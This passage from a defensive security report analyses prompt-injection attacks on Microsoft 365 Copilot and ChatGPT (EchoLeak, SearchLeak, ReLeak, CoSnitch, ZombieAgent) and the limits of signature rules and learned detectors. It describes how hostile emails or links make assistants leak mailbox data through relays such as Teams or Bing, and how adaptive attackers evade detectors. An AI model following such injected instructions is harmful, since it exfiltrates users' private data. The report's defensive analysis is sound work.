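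Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5. Both scores are based on an attacker who needs no account and no help from the victim. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because it assumed that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component.

A network rule could protect Langflow servers between the advisory and the upgrade, but Microsoft had already fixed its service for every customer when it published the EchoLeak advisory on 11 June, so a rule written after that would have protected nobody. A rule could have helped during the roughly four months between the report and the fix, but the details were still private.

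### Six connections and their owners

The table follows the attack across the network, for a customer whose mail goes directly to Microsoft.

| Step | Connection | What the customer's IPS receives |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Attacker's mail server to Microsoft | Nothing |
| The employee asks Copilot a question | Employee's browser to Microsoft | An encrypted session |
| Copilot retrieves the email and builds the prompt | Between Microsoft's own systems | Nothing |
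| Copilot returns the answer | Microsoft to the browser | An encrypted session |
| The browser loads the image | Browser to an approved Microsoft service | An encrypted session |
| That service requests the attacker's address | Microsoft to the attacker's server | Nothing |

Three of the six connections never cross the customer's network, including both that involve the attacker. The other three look like traffic from an employee using Microsoft 365. If the employee works from home without a VPN, those three bypass the company's IPS too.

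Some customers can read more than this. A company that routes incoming mail through its own gateway can inspect the email on arrival, and one with a decrypting outbound proxy can read the question, the answer and the image request. But companies that decrypt outbound traffic often exempt large services they trust, and Microsoft 365 is an obvious candidate. The employee's question is also harmless, so only the answer and the image request contain the stolen data.

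### The time between delivery and activation

A Langflow server runs the attacker's code almost as soon as the malicious request arrives. With EchoLeak, the email can sit in the mailbox for weeks. It does nothing until the employee asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve it, which may never happen.

Some invented numbers show how long this might take. Suppose each question has a 0.5% chance of retrieving the email and an employee asks ten questions per working day. After *n* questions, the chance that Copilot has retrieved the email at least once is

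1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

This comes to about 5% after one day and 63% after 20 working days. If the attacker sends the email to 100 such employees, they ask 1,000 questions on the first day, and the chance that at least one triggers the injection is over 99%. The formula assumes that each question is independent and that the email doesn't become harder to retrieve as it ages. The real chance per question may be much higher, because the researchers wrote their email so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many subjects.

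This delay causes several problems for a sensor. When the email arrives, the sensor can't determine whether a model will ever read it, and the same message is harmless in the mailbox of someone who doesn't use Copilot. When the model does read it, the attacker isn't connected to anything, so there is no suspicious source address to block. An IPS also inspects traffic only once, as it passes, so a new rule can't catch an email that has already been delivered.

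The delay can also help defenders. An administrator who learns about a malicious email can search stored mail and delete every copy before Copilot retrieves it, whereas deletion would come too late for an exploit that runs on arrival.

Injected instructions can outlast the message that delivered them. Varonis, a data security company, found a flaw in Copilot that it named CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301). TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that a malicious web page could plant instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions survived password changes and would have remained indefinitely, even if the source was deleted. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw on its servers.

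### What the CVE tells a rule writer

CVE-2025-3248 covers versions of a program that anyone can download, and its advisory includes a path. CVE-2025-32711, by contrast, is a flaw in a service that only Microsoft runs. GCVE tags the record "exclusively-hosted-service", and the version field in Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) contains only a dash. The description is a single sentence about command injection that lets an attacker disclose information, with no path, field or function name that a rule could use.

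Other Copilot records are just as vague. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes an October 2025 flaw with the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", and the same score of 9.3. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* also has that title. The titles don't show whether the three flaws have anything in common.

More detail about EchoLeak would help less than it did with Langflow, because attackers can reword the instructions as freely as any other prompt, so two EchoLeak emails may have no bytes in common. Ravia notes that good training data for a classifier is scarce for the same reason. A rule written for the researchers' own email would be an exploit signature for a message that, as far as anyone knows, no criminal has sent.

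Customers would do better to ask an IPS vendor how its product would handle the next prompt injection sent by email than whether it covers CVE-2025-32711, because that flaw no longer exists.

### Rules for the way out

However the attacker words the email, the data has to reach a machine that the attacker can read. That transfer is a more stable target for signatures than the email's instructions.

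The early version of EchoLeak, which used a link to the attacker's own domain, is the easiest to block. The browser would connect to that domain from the customer's network, so an egress allowlist, which permits connections only to approved destinations, would stop it without decrypting the traffic. But an allowlist is much harder to impose on office workers, who visit new websites all day, than on an inference server. Most companies would have to rely on a blocklist, which wouldn't include a fresh domain.

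The final version of the attack used an approved destination. Copilot's page had a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which sites it may load images from. The browser enforces the list itself, so the policy works despite encryption, and it did block images from arbitrary sites. But the list that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover every subdomain of a domain. One of the approved services, part of Microsoft Teams, would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker.

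This is server-side request forgery, the same type of flaw as in LMDeploy, but here the request goes to an external address. If a host on the allowlist will fetch any address a visitor supplies, the list in effect permits the whole internet. A customer's firewall has the same weakness because it must permit Microsoft's domains for the office software to work.

A sensor with decrypted traffic could do better than the allowlist by looking for image requests to a Microsoft service that contain another site's address as a parameter. Employees also make legitimate requests of this kind, for example when Teams previews a link. The rule could also require that the request came from Copilot's page, which browsers often record in a header. That should remove most of the false alarms, but the rule's author would first have to know which services fetch addresses passed to them.

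Reddy and Gujral suggest a stricter way to handle images, a signed media proxy. The application loads images only through its own proxy, and only if the address has a valid, unexpired signature from the application. The model can write any address into an answer, but it can't produce the signature. This works however the email is worded, as long as the application never signs an address just because the model wrote it. A simpler option is to show no outside images, which is a small loss for users of an assistant that mostly writes text.

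The paper also includes a table of which defences would stop which steps of the attack. The accompanying text refers to "our tests", but the limitations section states that the work involved no experiments, so the table is only an informed opinion. It credits a strict content security policy with closing the gap that EchoLeak used, which would be true only if the policy allowed no service that fetches URLs on behalf of others.

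### SearchLeak and ReLeak

Two sets of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026 show how well these controls work. Researchers found both, and Microsoft has fixed them. There is no known exploitation of the second set.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack chain, CVE-2026-42824, that begins with a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contains a prompt. When the victim clicks it, Copilot runs the prompt, searches the victim's mailbox and puts what it finds in an image address. The image request goes to Bing, which the content security policy allows, and Bing fetches the attacker's address. Bing's domain was on the list Ravia published a year earlier, and removing the Teams route would not have closed this one.

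In SearchLeak, the attacker's text goes straight into the prompt when the victim clicks a link, so it isn't an indirect injection in the same sense as EchoLeak. This makes it easier to match, because the text crosses the customer's network at the moment of the attack, at a fixed path and in a named parameter, and a sensor with decrypted traffic could inspect it. Varonis recommends looking for links to Copilot's search page whose parameter contains HTML tags or instructions about image addresses. A rule for the tags would be fairly precise, since people rarely type HTML into a search box, but attackers could evade a rule for the instructions by rewording them.

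Even a readable prompt may not show what an attacker wants. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an earlier Varonis attack on the consumer version of Copilot. The first prompt told Copilot to get further instructions from the attacker's server, and those later instructions requested particular data.

ReLeak is a closer match for EchoLeak. In December 2026, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) announced three more zero-click chains that start with an email. Simonovich works at Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Security's research department, so the same group made both discoveries. Its parent company, Cato Networks, sells both an IPS and protection for AI systems. NEXO CAUSAL's *ReLeak* (2026) explains that, as in EchoLeak, the email sits unread until the victim makes a legitimate request and Copilot retrieves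 it.

The three chains differ in how the data leaves. Pravda.ru's *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* gives the details, and the table adds the two versions of EchoLeak and SearchLeak for comparison.

| Way out | Attacks that used it | Does the data leave through the customer's network? | Control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to the attacker's site, which the victim clicks | Early EchoLeak | Yes | The customer's egress allowlist |
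| An image that an approved Microsoft service relays | Final EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak | Yes, to Microsoft | Microsoft's image policy, or a customer rule on decrypted traffic |
| A saved file containing a link, which Microsoft's background processes open | ReLeak | No | Microsoft's own egress controls |
| Code that Copilot runs in Microsoft's cloud | ReLeak | No | Microsoft's own egress controls |

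The image route went through Bing again. The researchers reported ReLeak to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, at least six weeks after Varonis published SearchLeak. It is unclear whether both attacks used the same Bing function, but an earlier fix evidently didn't stop Bing from acting as a relay.

For the file route, Copilot saved a document to the victim's OneDrive or SharePoint containing a link with the stolen data in it. Microsoft's background processes followed the link one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, although nobody had opened the file. In the last chain, Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to the attacker's server. The environment running that code allowed the outgoing traffic, although Microsoft's documentation describes such traffic as blocked.

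Customers can't block these two routes with egress rules on their own networks, even with full decryption, because the data goes from Microsoft's cloud to the attacker and there is no request for a rule to match. Removing images and links from answers wouldn't help either, because the answer doesn't carry the data. Microsoft can still apply an egress allowlist inside its own cloud, and the code environment was supposed to have an even stricter control. Microsoft released its fixes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, so at least one route stayed open for almost three months after the last report.

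The Hacker News also describes ZombieAgent, a zero-click attack on ChatGPT that uses the apps a user has connected to it. The attack sends stolen data one character at a time, using a separate URL for each letter or digit. A rule that checks outgoing URLs for passwords or customer names would match nothing. A rule that counts requests to one unfamiliar domain might detect the attack, if those requests cross a network with a sensor on it.

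### Keeping strangers' text away from private data

Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Egress controls are meant to block the ways out, but ReLeak suggests that a large office suite has too many for a customer to find and close. The alternative is to keep private data and untrusted text apart.

Ravia calls the underlying flaw an "LLM scope violation", in which text from outside the company gets the model to use data from inside it without the user's consent. Reddy and Gujral recommend that Copilot draw on internal sources by default and include outside emails only when the user asks. An attacker's email then wouldn't be in the prompt when an employee asks about an internal project. It could still be there when the employee asks for a summary of today's mail, but Copilot wouldn't have to load confidential files to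 write that summary. The application can enforce this using the sender's address and the location of each file, without interpreting the text.

Copilot becomes less useful if it can't combine outside emails with internal files. A salesperson, for example, may well want an answer that draws on both a customer's emails and the company's price list. A company could allow the combination for some staff and forbid it for those who handle the most sensitive files. It can also reduce the damage from a leak by tightening permissions, because Copilot can leak only what the employee's account can open, and many accounts can open far more than their owners need.

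Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. An administrator can check such a setting by sending an employee an email from an outside account containing an invented fact, such as the name of a fake project, then asking Copilot about the project. If the answer includes the fact, outside email is still reaching the model.

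## Learned detectors placed inline by Cloudflare and Snort

Rules that match specific words miss reworded prompts because somebody has to list the words in advance. A learned detector is a model trained on examples of attacks and harmless traffic. It gives each new request a score, so it can catch an attack that matches no pattern in a rule file. Cisco has added one to Snort, called SnortML, which detects code injection. Cloudflare, whose proxies sit in front of its customers' websites, offers one for prompt injection as part of AI Security for Apps. The evidence for learned detection is much better for code injection than for prompt injection.

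### How SnortML scores a request

Cisco released SnortML as open source in March 2024. *Talos launching new machine learning-based exploit detection engine* (Stultz, 2024) describes its two parts, an engine that loads trained models and an inspector that passes web requests to them. The inspector uses HTTP data that Snort has already decoded, mainly the query string, which is the part of a web address that carries values such as a search term or an order number. An operator can also include the body of a POST request as input.

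The model processes this input as a sequence of bytes. In Stultz's example, the first layer converts each byte into a list of numbers, the second processes the lists in order while keeping a record of earlier ones, and the last outputs the probability that the input contains an exploit. Training adjusts the numbers inside these layers until known attacks get high probabilities and normal inputs get low ones. When the probability is high enough, Snort raises alert 411:1, which the operator can set to block. Stultz trained the example on only two samples, and it still detected a variation of the SQL injection. That is weak evidence, because a model trained on so little might also flag many harmless requests.

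SnortML runs in parallel with the signatures, according to Cisco's *Detecting Zero-days with SnortML White Paper* (2024), so a request can trigger either or both. The first version looked only for SQL injection. In version 10.0 of its firewall software, Cisco added command injection, which inserts operating system commands into a field, and cross-site scripting, which plants a script that runs in another visitor's browser. In a Cisco demonstration, SnortML blocked a cross-site scripting attack on court software for which no signature was active.

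SnortML doesn't address prompts. Cisco doesn't list prompt injection among the attacks SnortML detects. Prompts normally travel in a POST body, and SnortML inspects 0 bytes of the body by default, according to Cisco's *Snort 3 Inspector Reference*. If an operator raised that limit, SnortML might flag a student's request to explain malicious SQL, but it would have no reason to flag a polite sentence telling an LLM to ignore its developer.

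The same default affects AI servers. The Langflow exploits carried their Python in POST bodies, so none of it would reach SnortML with the depth at 0. With a higher depth, the command-injection model might recognise the shell commands in some payloads, but Cisco doesn't claim to have trained it on Python. Cisco's *SnortML* notes that version 10.1 expanded the HTTP content inspected and that defaults vary between releases, so operators have to check the default in their own release.

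A learned detector can catch attacks without a new rule for every flaw, but it still depends on the operator's settings and on traffic it can read. Cisco enables rule 411:1 by default only in its Maximum Detection policy, because the inspector may slow the device. HTTPS traffic has to be decrypted before the model can inspect it. The rule's action and the inspection depth are separate settings, so an operator can set the rule to block while the model receives no request bodies.

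Stack Overflow's *When the Sensor Starts Thinking* describes two more limits of SnortML. SnortML scores only the first 1,024 bytes of a long query, and it scores each request separately. If an attacker sends two harmless-looking probes and then an exploit, the probes don't affect the exploit's score.

### Vendors' own figures for code injection

Cisco tested SnortML on web addresses from three mostly harmless collections. The rates below follow from its counts.

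| Collection (Cisco's own test) | Queries | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The 1,000 most visited websites | 14,148 | 52 | 0.37% |
| The 5,000 most visited websites | 279,271 | 35 | 0.013% |
| Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web | 9,836,863 | 243 | 0.0025% |

The highest rate is about 150 times the lowest, so customers can't assume that any of these rates will hold on their own networks. In Common Crawl, SnortML also flagged 220 real attacks, so nearly half of its alerts were correct. Cisco reports no missed attacks there, but doesn't explain how it checked the more than nine million unflagged queries.

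SnortML also caught 539 of 540 attacks from a commercial traffic generator, but Snort already had signatures for all of them. The test shows that the model can detect many of the attacks that signatures cover, but not whether it can catch attacks that have no signature, which is its purpose.

Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, gives a fuller account of what learning adds. In 2022 it described two models for web requests, trained on traffic from attack tools, live networks and the company's own IPS. These are again the vendor's figures:

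| Model | Attacks detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| SQL injection | 90% | 0.02% |
| Command injection | 92% | 0.011% |

If one request in 10,000 were an attack, as in the earlier example for word rules, 31% of the SQL model's alerts and 46% of the command model's would be real.

One of Unit 42's examples is an attack that adds an always-true condition to a database query, such as a number being equal to itself. A testing tool called sqlmap can generate these conditions with a different number each time. A signature for one number misses the rest, whereas the model learned the general form. The example slightly overstates the model's advantage, since a regular expression can also match any number that equals itself. But someone would have to anticipate that form and write the expression, then do the same for each of the other forms.

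A request that Unit 42 saw on 29 April 2022 is more persuasive because it seemed to be a previously unknown attack on smart devices, with a path and parameters new to the researchers. The company's IPS raised no alert in its default configuration, but the model gave the request a high score because it looked like command injection. The attacker's server went offline soon afterwards, so Unit 42 couldn't verify all the details. Unit 42 also gives no separate detection rate for flaws that were absent from the training data, which is the figure a buyer would most want.

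### Cloudflare's injection score

Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a detector that scores each prompt from 1 to 99. Scores below 20 indicate a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 a moderate one, and 50 or more a low one. The detector writes the score to a field but doesn't block anything. Customers write rules that use the field. One of Cloudflare's example rules matches any prompt that scores below 20 and is sent to a specific chat endpoint.

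The customer can then log the request, block it or present the sender with a challenge. Cloudflare uses a score because some prompts are ambiguous. For example, a request for a story can resemble an injection without being one.

Cloudflare also suggests combining the score with other signals. A rule can require both a low injection score and signs that a program sent the request. This should reduce false alarms, but it also misses an attacker who types the prompt by hand.

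The detector works at position 1, in front of the application. Cloudflare's proxy already handles the request, so the detector doesn't need a copy of decrypted traffic from elsewhere, unlike a customer's sensor behind a separate proxy. Like any sensor at that position, it would miss an injection such as EchoLeak's, which reached Copilot through the mailbox.

Cloudflare's description of the score gives no training data, detection rate, false alarm rate or delay, so the customer has to find a suitable threshold by experiment. Cloudflare advises starting with a rule that logs prompts scoring below 40, reading them, and lowering the threshold if many are legitimate or raising it if attacks are getting through. However, an attack that scores 60 never appears in that log. To find missed attacks, the customer would have to send test attacks or also log a sample of higher-scoring prompts, which would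 include private prompts from people who had done nothing suspicious.

### Why success with code doesn't carry over

A SQL injection has to follow the database's grammar, so it needs quotation marks, keywords or other syntax that a surname or an order number rarely contains. Shops and hospitals use databases with much the same grammar, so what a model learns from attacks on one company is useful at another.

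Prompts have no equivalent, because the same sentence can be an ordinary request from an employee and an attack from a stranger. A detector that receives only the text can't tell who wrote it. During training, the detector learns whatever separates the attack examples from the harmless ones, which may be their subject, their formatting or the dataset they came from.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's internal state as it processed prompts from 18 datasets (about 105,000 prompts in total), then measured how well the classifiers ranked attacks above harmless prompts. The measure, AUC, is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn, training on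 the rest and testing on the one left out.

A second classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Eleven of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of them was enough to classify the prompt correctly. Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts explain the whole drop. Removing the 14 identified shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features could substitute for them.

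Learning still helps detect reworded attacks. Shire and Kim compared trained detectors with a set of keywords and regular expressions on about 3,900 test prompts. The patterns caught only 3.5% of the injections. On a related set of test prompts, the best trained detector caught 96% to 100% of them, depending on the type of attack, and flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. But the test prompts came from the same kinds of source as the training prompts, and Fomin's experiment suggests that detectors tested this way would do worse on new traffic.

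### Independent tests of prompt detectors

Several research groups have tested released detectors on material unlike the usual benchmarks. *LongPIBench* (2026), for example, hides instructions in long documents such as academic papers and CVs. The table compares four detectors across three studies. Prompt Guard 2 comes from Meta, and the ProtectAI detector is a free model from a security company. Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor, so the result for Fomin's own classifier is a vendor's figure, but the other detectors in that study are not Zenity's.

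| Detector | Test | Attacks detected | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Prompt Guard 2 | Shire and Kim: mixed injections, and harmless prompts about security | 37% | 15% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Fomin: indirect injections, and ordinary harmless text | 37% | 0.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | *LongPIBench*: academic papers | 100% | 75% |
| ProtectAI | Shire and Kim: the same sets as above | 86% | 22% |
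| ProtectAI | Fomin: the same sets as above | 8% | 4.2% |
| PIShield | *LongPIBench*: academic papers | 66% | 0% |
| PIShield | *LongPIBench*: CVs | 55% | 0% |
| Fomin's classifier (vendor's figure) | Fomin: indirect injections from datasets absent from training | 53% | 3.7% |

The studies may have used different versions of the same detector, and their harmless items differ too much for a fair ranking. The table is more useful for showing how much a single product's results vary, which makes any one row a poor guide to the others. ProtectAI's detector caught most of the injections in one study and almost none of the indirect ones in another. Prompt Guard 2 almost never flagged ordinary text but flagged three quarters of the harmless papers.

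*LongPIBench* tested nine detectors on the papers. Three flagged every harmless paper, and two missed every attack. These errors are a particular problem at position 2, where prompts include any documents the application has added.

The subject of a prompt also affects detection. One of Shire and Kim's smaller detectors caught nearly all the attacks phrased in medical language, but only 44% of those phrased in programming terms. Another flagged a quarter of harmless legal texts. Formatting had an even larger effect. When the researchers wrapped harmless prompts in JSON, surrounded them with other text or put a system-style heading in front, the detector that had done best on ordinary prompts flagged 81% of them. These prompts were hard cases even before reformatting because they were about security, but requests to a model interface are usually in JSON.

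Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for their three trained detectors, and none kept false alarms on security-related prompts from public collections to 10% or less while also keeping the F1 score on the main test at 0.95 or higher. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest average false alarm rate for any detector was about 23%.

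One detector's scores for the harmless prompts show why. It gave 63% of them a probability of attack below 0.1 and 32% a probability above 0.9, with few in between. Adjusting the threshold corrects only mistakes that score near it, and most of this detector's mistakes scored above 0.9. Cloudflare's customers can set their own thresholds, but this helps only if Cloudflare's detector scores its mistakes nearer the middle, and Cloudflare doesn't report whether it does.

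Retraining can also change what a score means. Shire and Kim trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting values, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The five versions performed about equally well, each at its own best threshold. A customer who keeps an old threshold after a vendor updates its model could therefore get different results unless the vendor keeps the scoring scale constant.

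Shire and Kim also tried adding harmless security prompts to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts they wrote themselves but left many on prompts from public collections. They didn't test whether training on those collections would help. That may be a fairly simple remedy, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

### Attackers who adapt

All those tests used fixed attacks. Attackers who adapt to a defence do much better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), an automated attacker drove the detectors' miss rate close to 100% without access to their internals.

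*Confidently Wrong* also measured three released detectors against fixed attacks, using thresholds chosen on a clean benchmark. The detectors let through most of the injections that worked on live models, and were often confident that these attacks were harmless. An operator who sends only uncertain scores to a human reviewer would never see those attacks. The usual measure of calibration, which compares a detector's confidence with how often it is right, can hide these confident errors because harmless prompts dominate the average.

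According to the Stack Overflow article, nobody has published a test of SnortML against attackers who try to evade it, so it is unclear how well it would hold up. Attackers who write code can adapt too, though they have less freedom than those who write prompts.

### Delay per request

An inline detector delays every request it checks. Cisco reports 350 microseconds for a SnortML verdict on a 4.7 GHz processor, so one core doing nothing else could check about 2,900 requests a second. Prompt detectors are slower because they need larger models. Corll measured a median of 49 milliseconds for a small Meta model, about 140 times Cisco's figure.

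*Gate AI* (2026) reports similar figures, measured by the developers, for a prompt detector of the same name. The median delay was 53 milliseconds and the mean 104, but one request in twenty took 571 milliseconds or longer. The long delays probably come from a second stage of analysis that the system runs only on some prompts.

For a chatbot that takes several seconds to reply, 53 milliseconds hardly matters. Agents are more sensitive because one task may involve many calls to the model. With 20 calls in a row, the average total delay would be about two seconds. If slow checks occurred independently, the chance of at least one taking 571 milliseconds or longer would be

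1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Checking a copy of the traffic, as an IDS does, avoids the delay but gives up blocking.

### The dispute over AI firewalls

An AI firewall inspects the text going into a model, and often the text coming out. Companies that sell AI firewalls argue that signature tools can't inspect prompts. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks in Generative AI Systems* (Alshammari and Alsaleh, 2026), a paper from a university department, similarly says that conventional intrusion detection systems aren't designed to inspect the meaning of prompts. This is true of most rules, including nearly all of those for Langflow. The Juniper and Check Point entries for prompt injection are exceptions, but they are probably weak because any pattern of words misses most rewordings.

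The argument is less convincing as a reason to replace signatures. The attacks on Langflow's code validator contained no prompt, so a detector that scores prompts could not have caught them. A company with an AI firewall but no IPS rules could filter its chatbot's prompts and still let an attacker run code on the server behind it. Tests of released detectors also show that they can misjudge the prompts they do inspect.

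Defenders of layered inspection reply that signatures and trained models catch different attacks. The Stack Overflow article makes this case for SnortML, arguing that signatures match known exploits with few false alarms, the model catches variants, and an alert from both deserves more confidence than one from the model alone. An operator could block traffic when both raise an alert and only log it when the model alone does, but this would let through the new attacks the model was added to catch.

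Alshammari and Alsaleh's own system offers some evidence for layering defenses in front of a language model. It combines keyword matching, rules about a user's whole session, and a model trained only on harmless interactions. In a test with 900 malicious and 200 harmless prompts, it caught 81% of the attacks. Judging by their figures, keyword matching alone caught 54%, the trained model added 18 percentage points, and the session rules added 9.

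The same figures also imply about 22 false alarms among the 200 harmless prompts, or 11%. The reported precision is still 0.971 because more than four fifths of the test prompts were attacks. The system took 2.3 seconds on average to detect an attack and uses features of the model's reply, so it is better suited to raising alerts than to blocking prompts.

Layers help most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose a rule catches 50% of attacks and a model catches 60%. If their misses are independent, together they catch

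1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%

If the model already catches everything the rule does, the total stays at 60%. Blocking on either alert also blocks every harmless request that either one flags. The two methods may share a weakness. Shire and Kim's keyword rules hardly ever fired on ordinary test prompts but flagged 23% of the harmless prompts about security, and the trained detectors had trouble with the same set.

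Others hold that only limits on what the model may do give assurance, because an attacker who can keep trying will eventually get past any imperfect detector, even one that catches 95% of attempts. A model without permission to send email can't send any, however persuasive the prompt. Sandboxes and egress controls impose such limits. Glukhov and colleagues' argument that every filter judging meaning must fail on some input also supports this view.

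This third position is most convincing where a single successful attack would be serious, as with an agent that could transfer money or read every employee's mail. Detectors are still useful, because the limits have to leave the product able to do its job. A bank's assistant that can read a customer's account but can't move money is safe from an injected transfer. An injection could still make it misstate the bank's fees to the customer, since that requires only permission to answer questions. A detector might catch some of those prompts, and missing the others may be acceptable because each does little damage.
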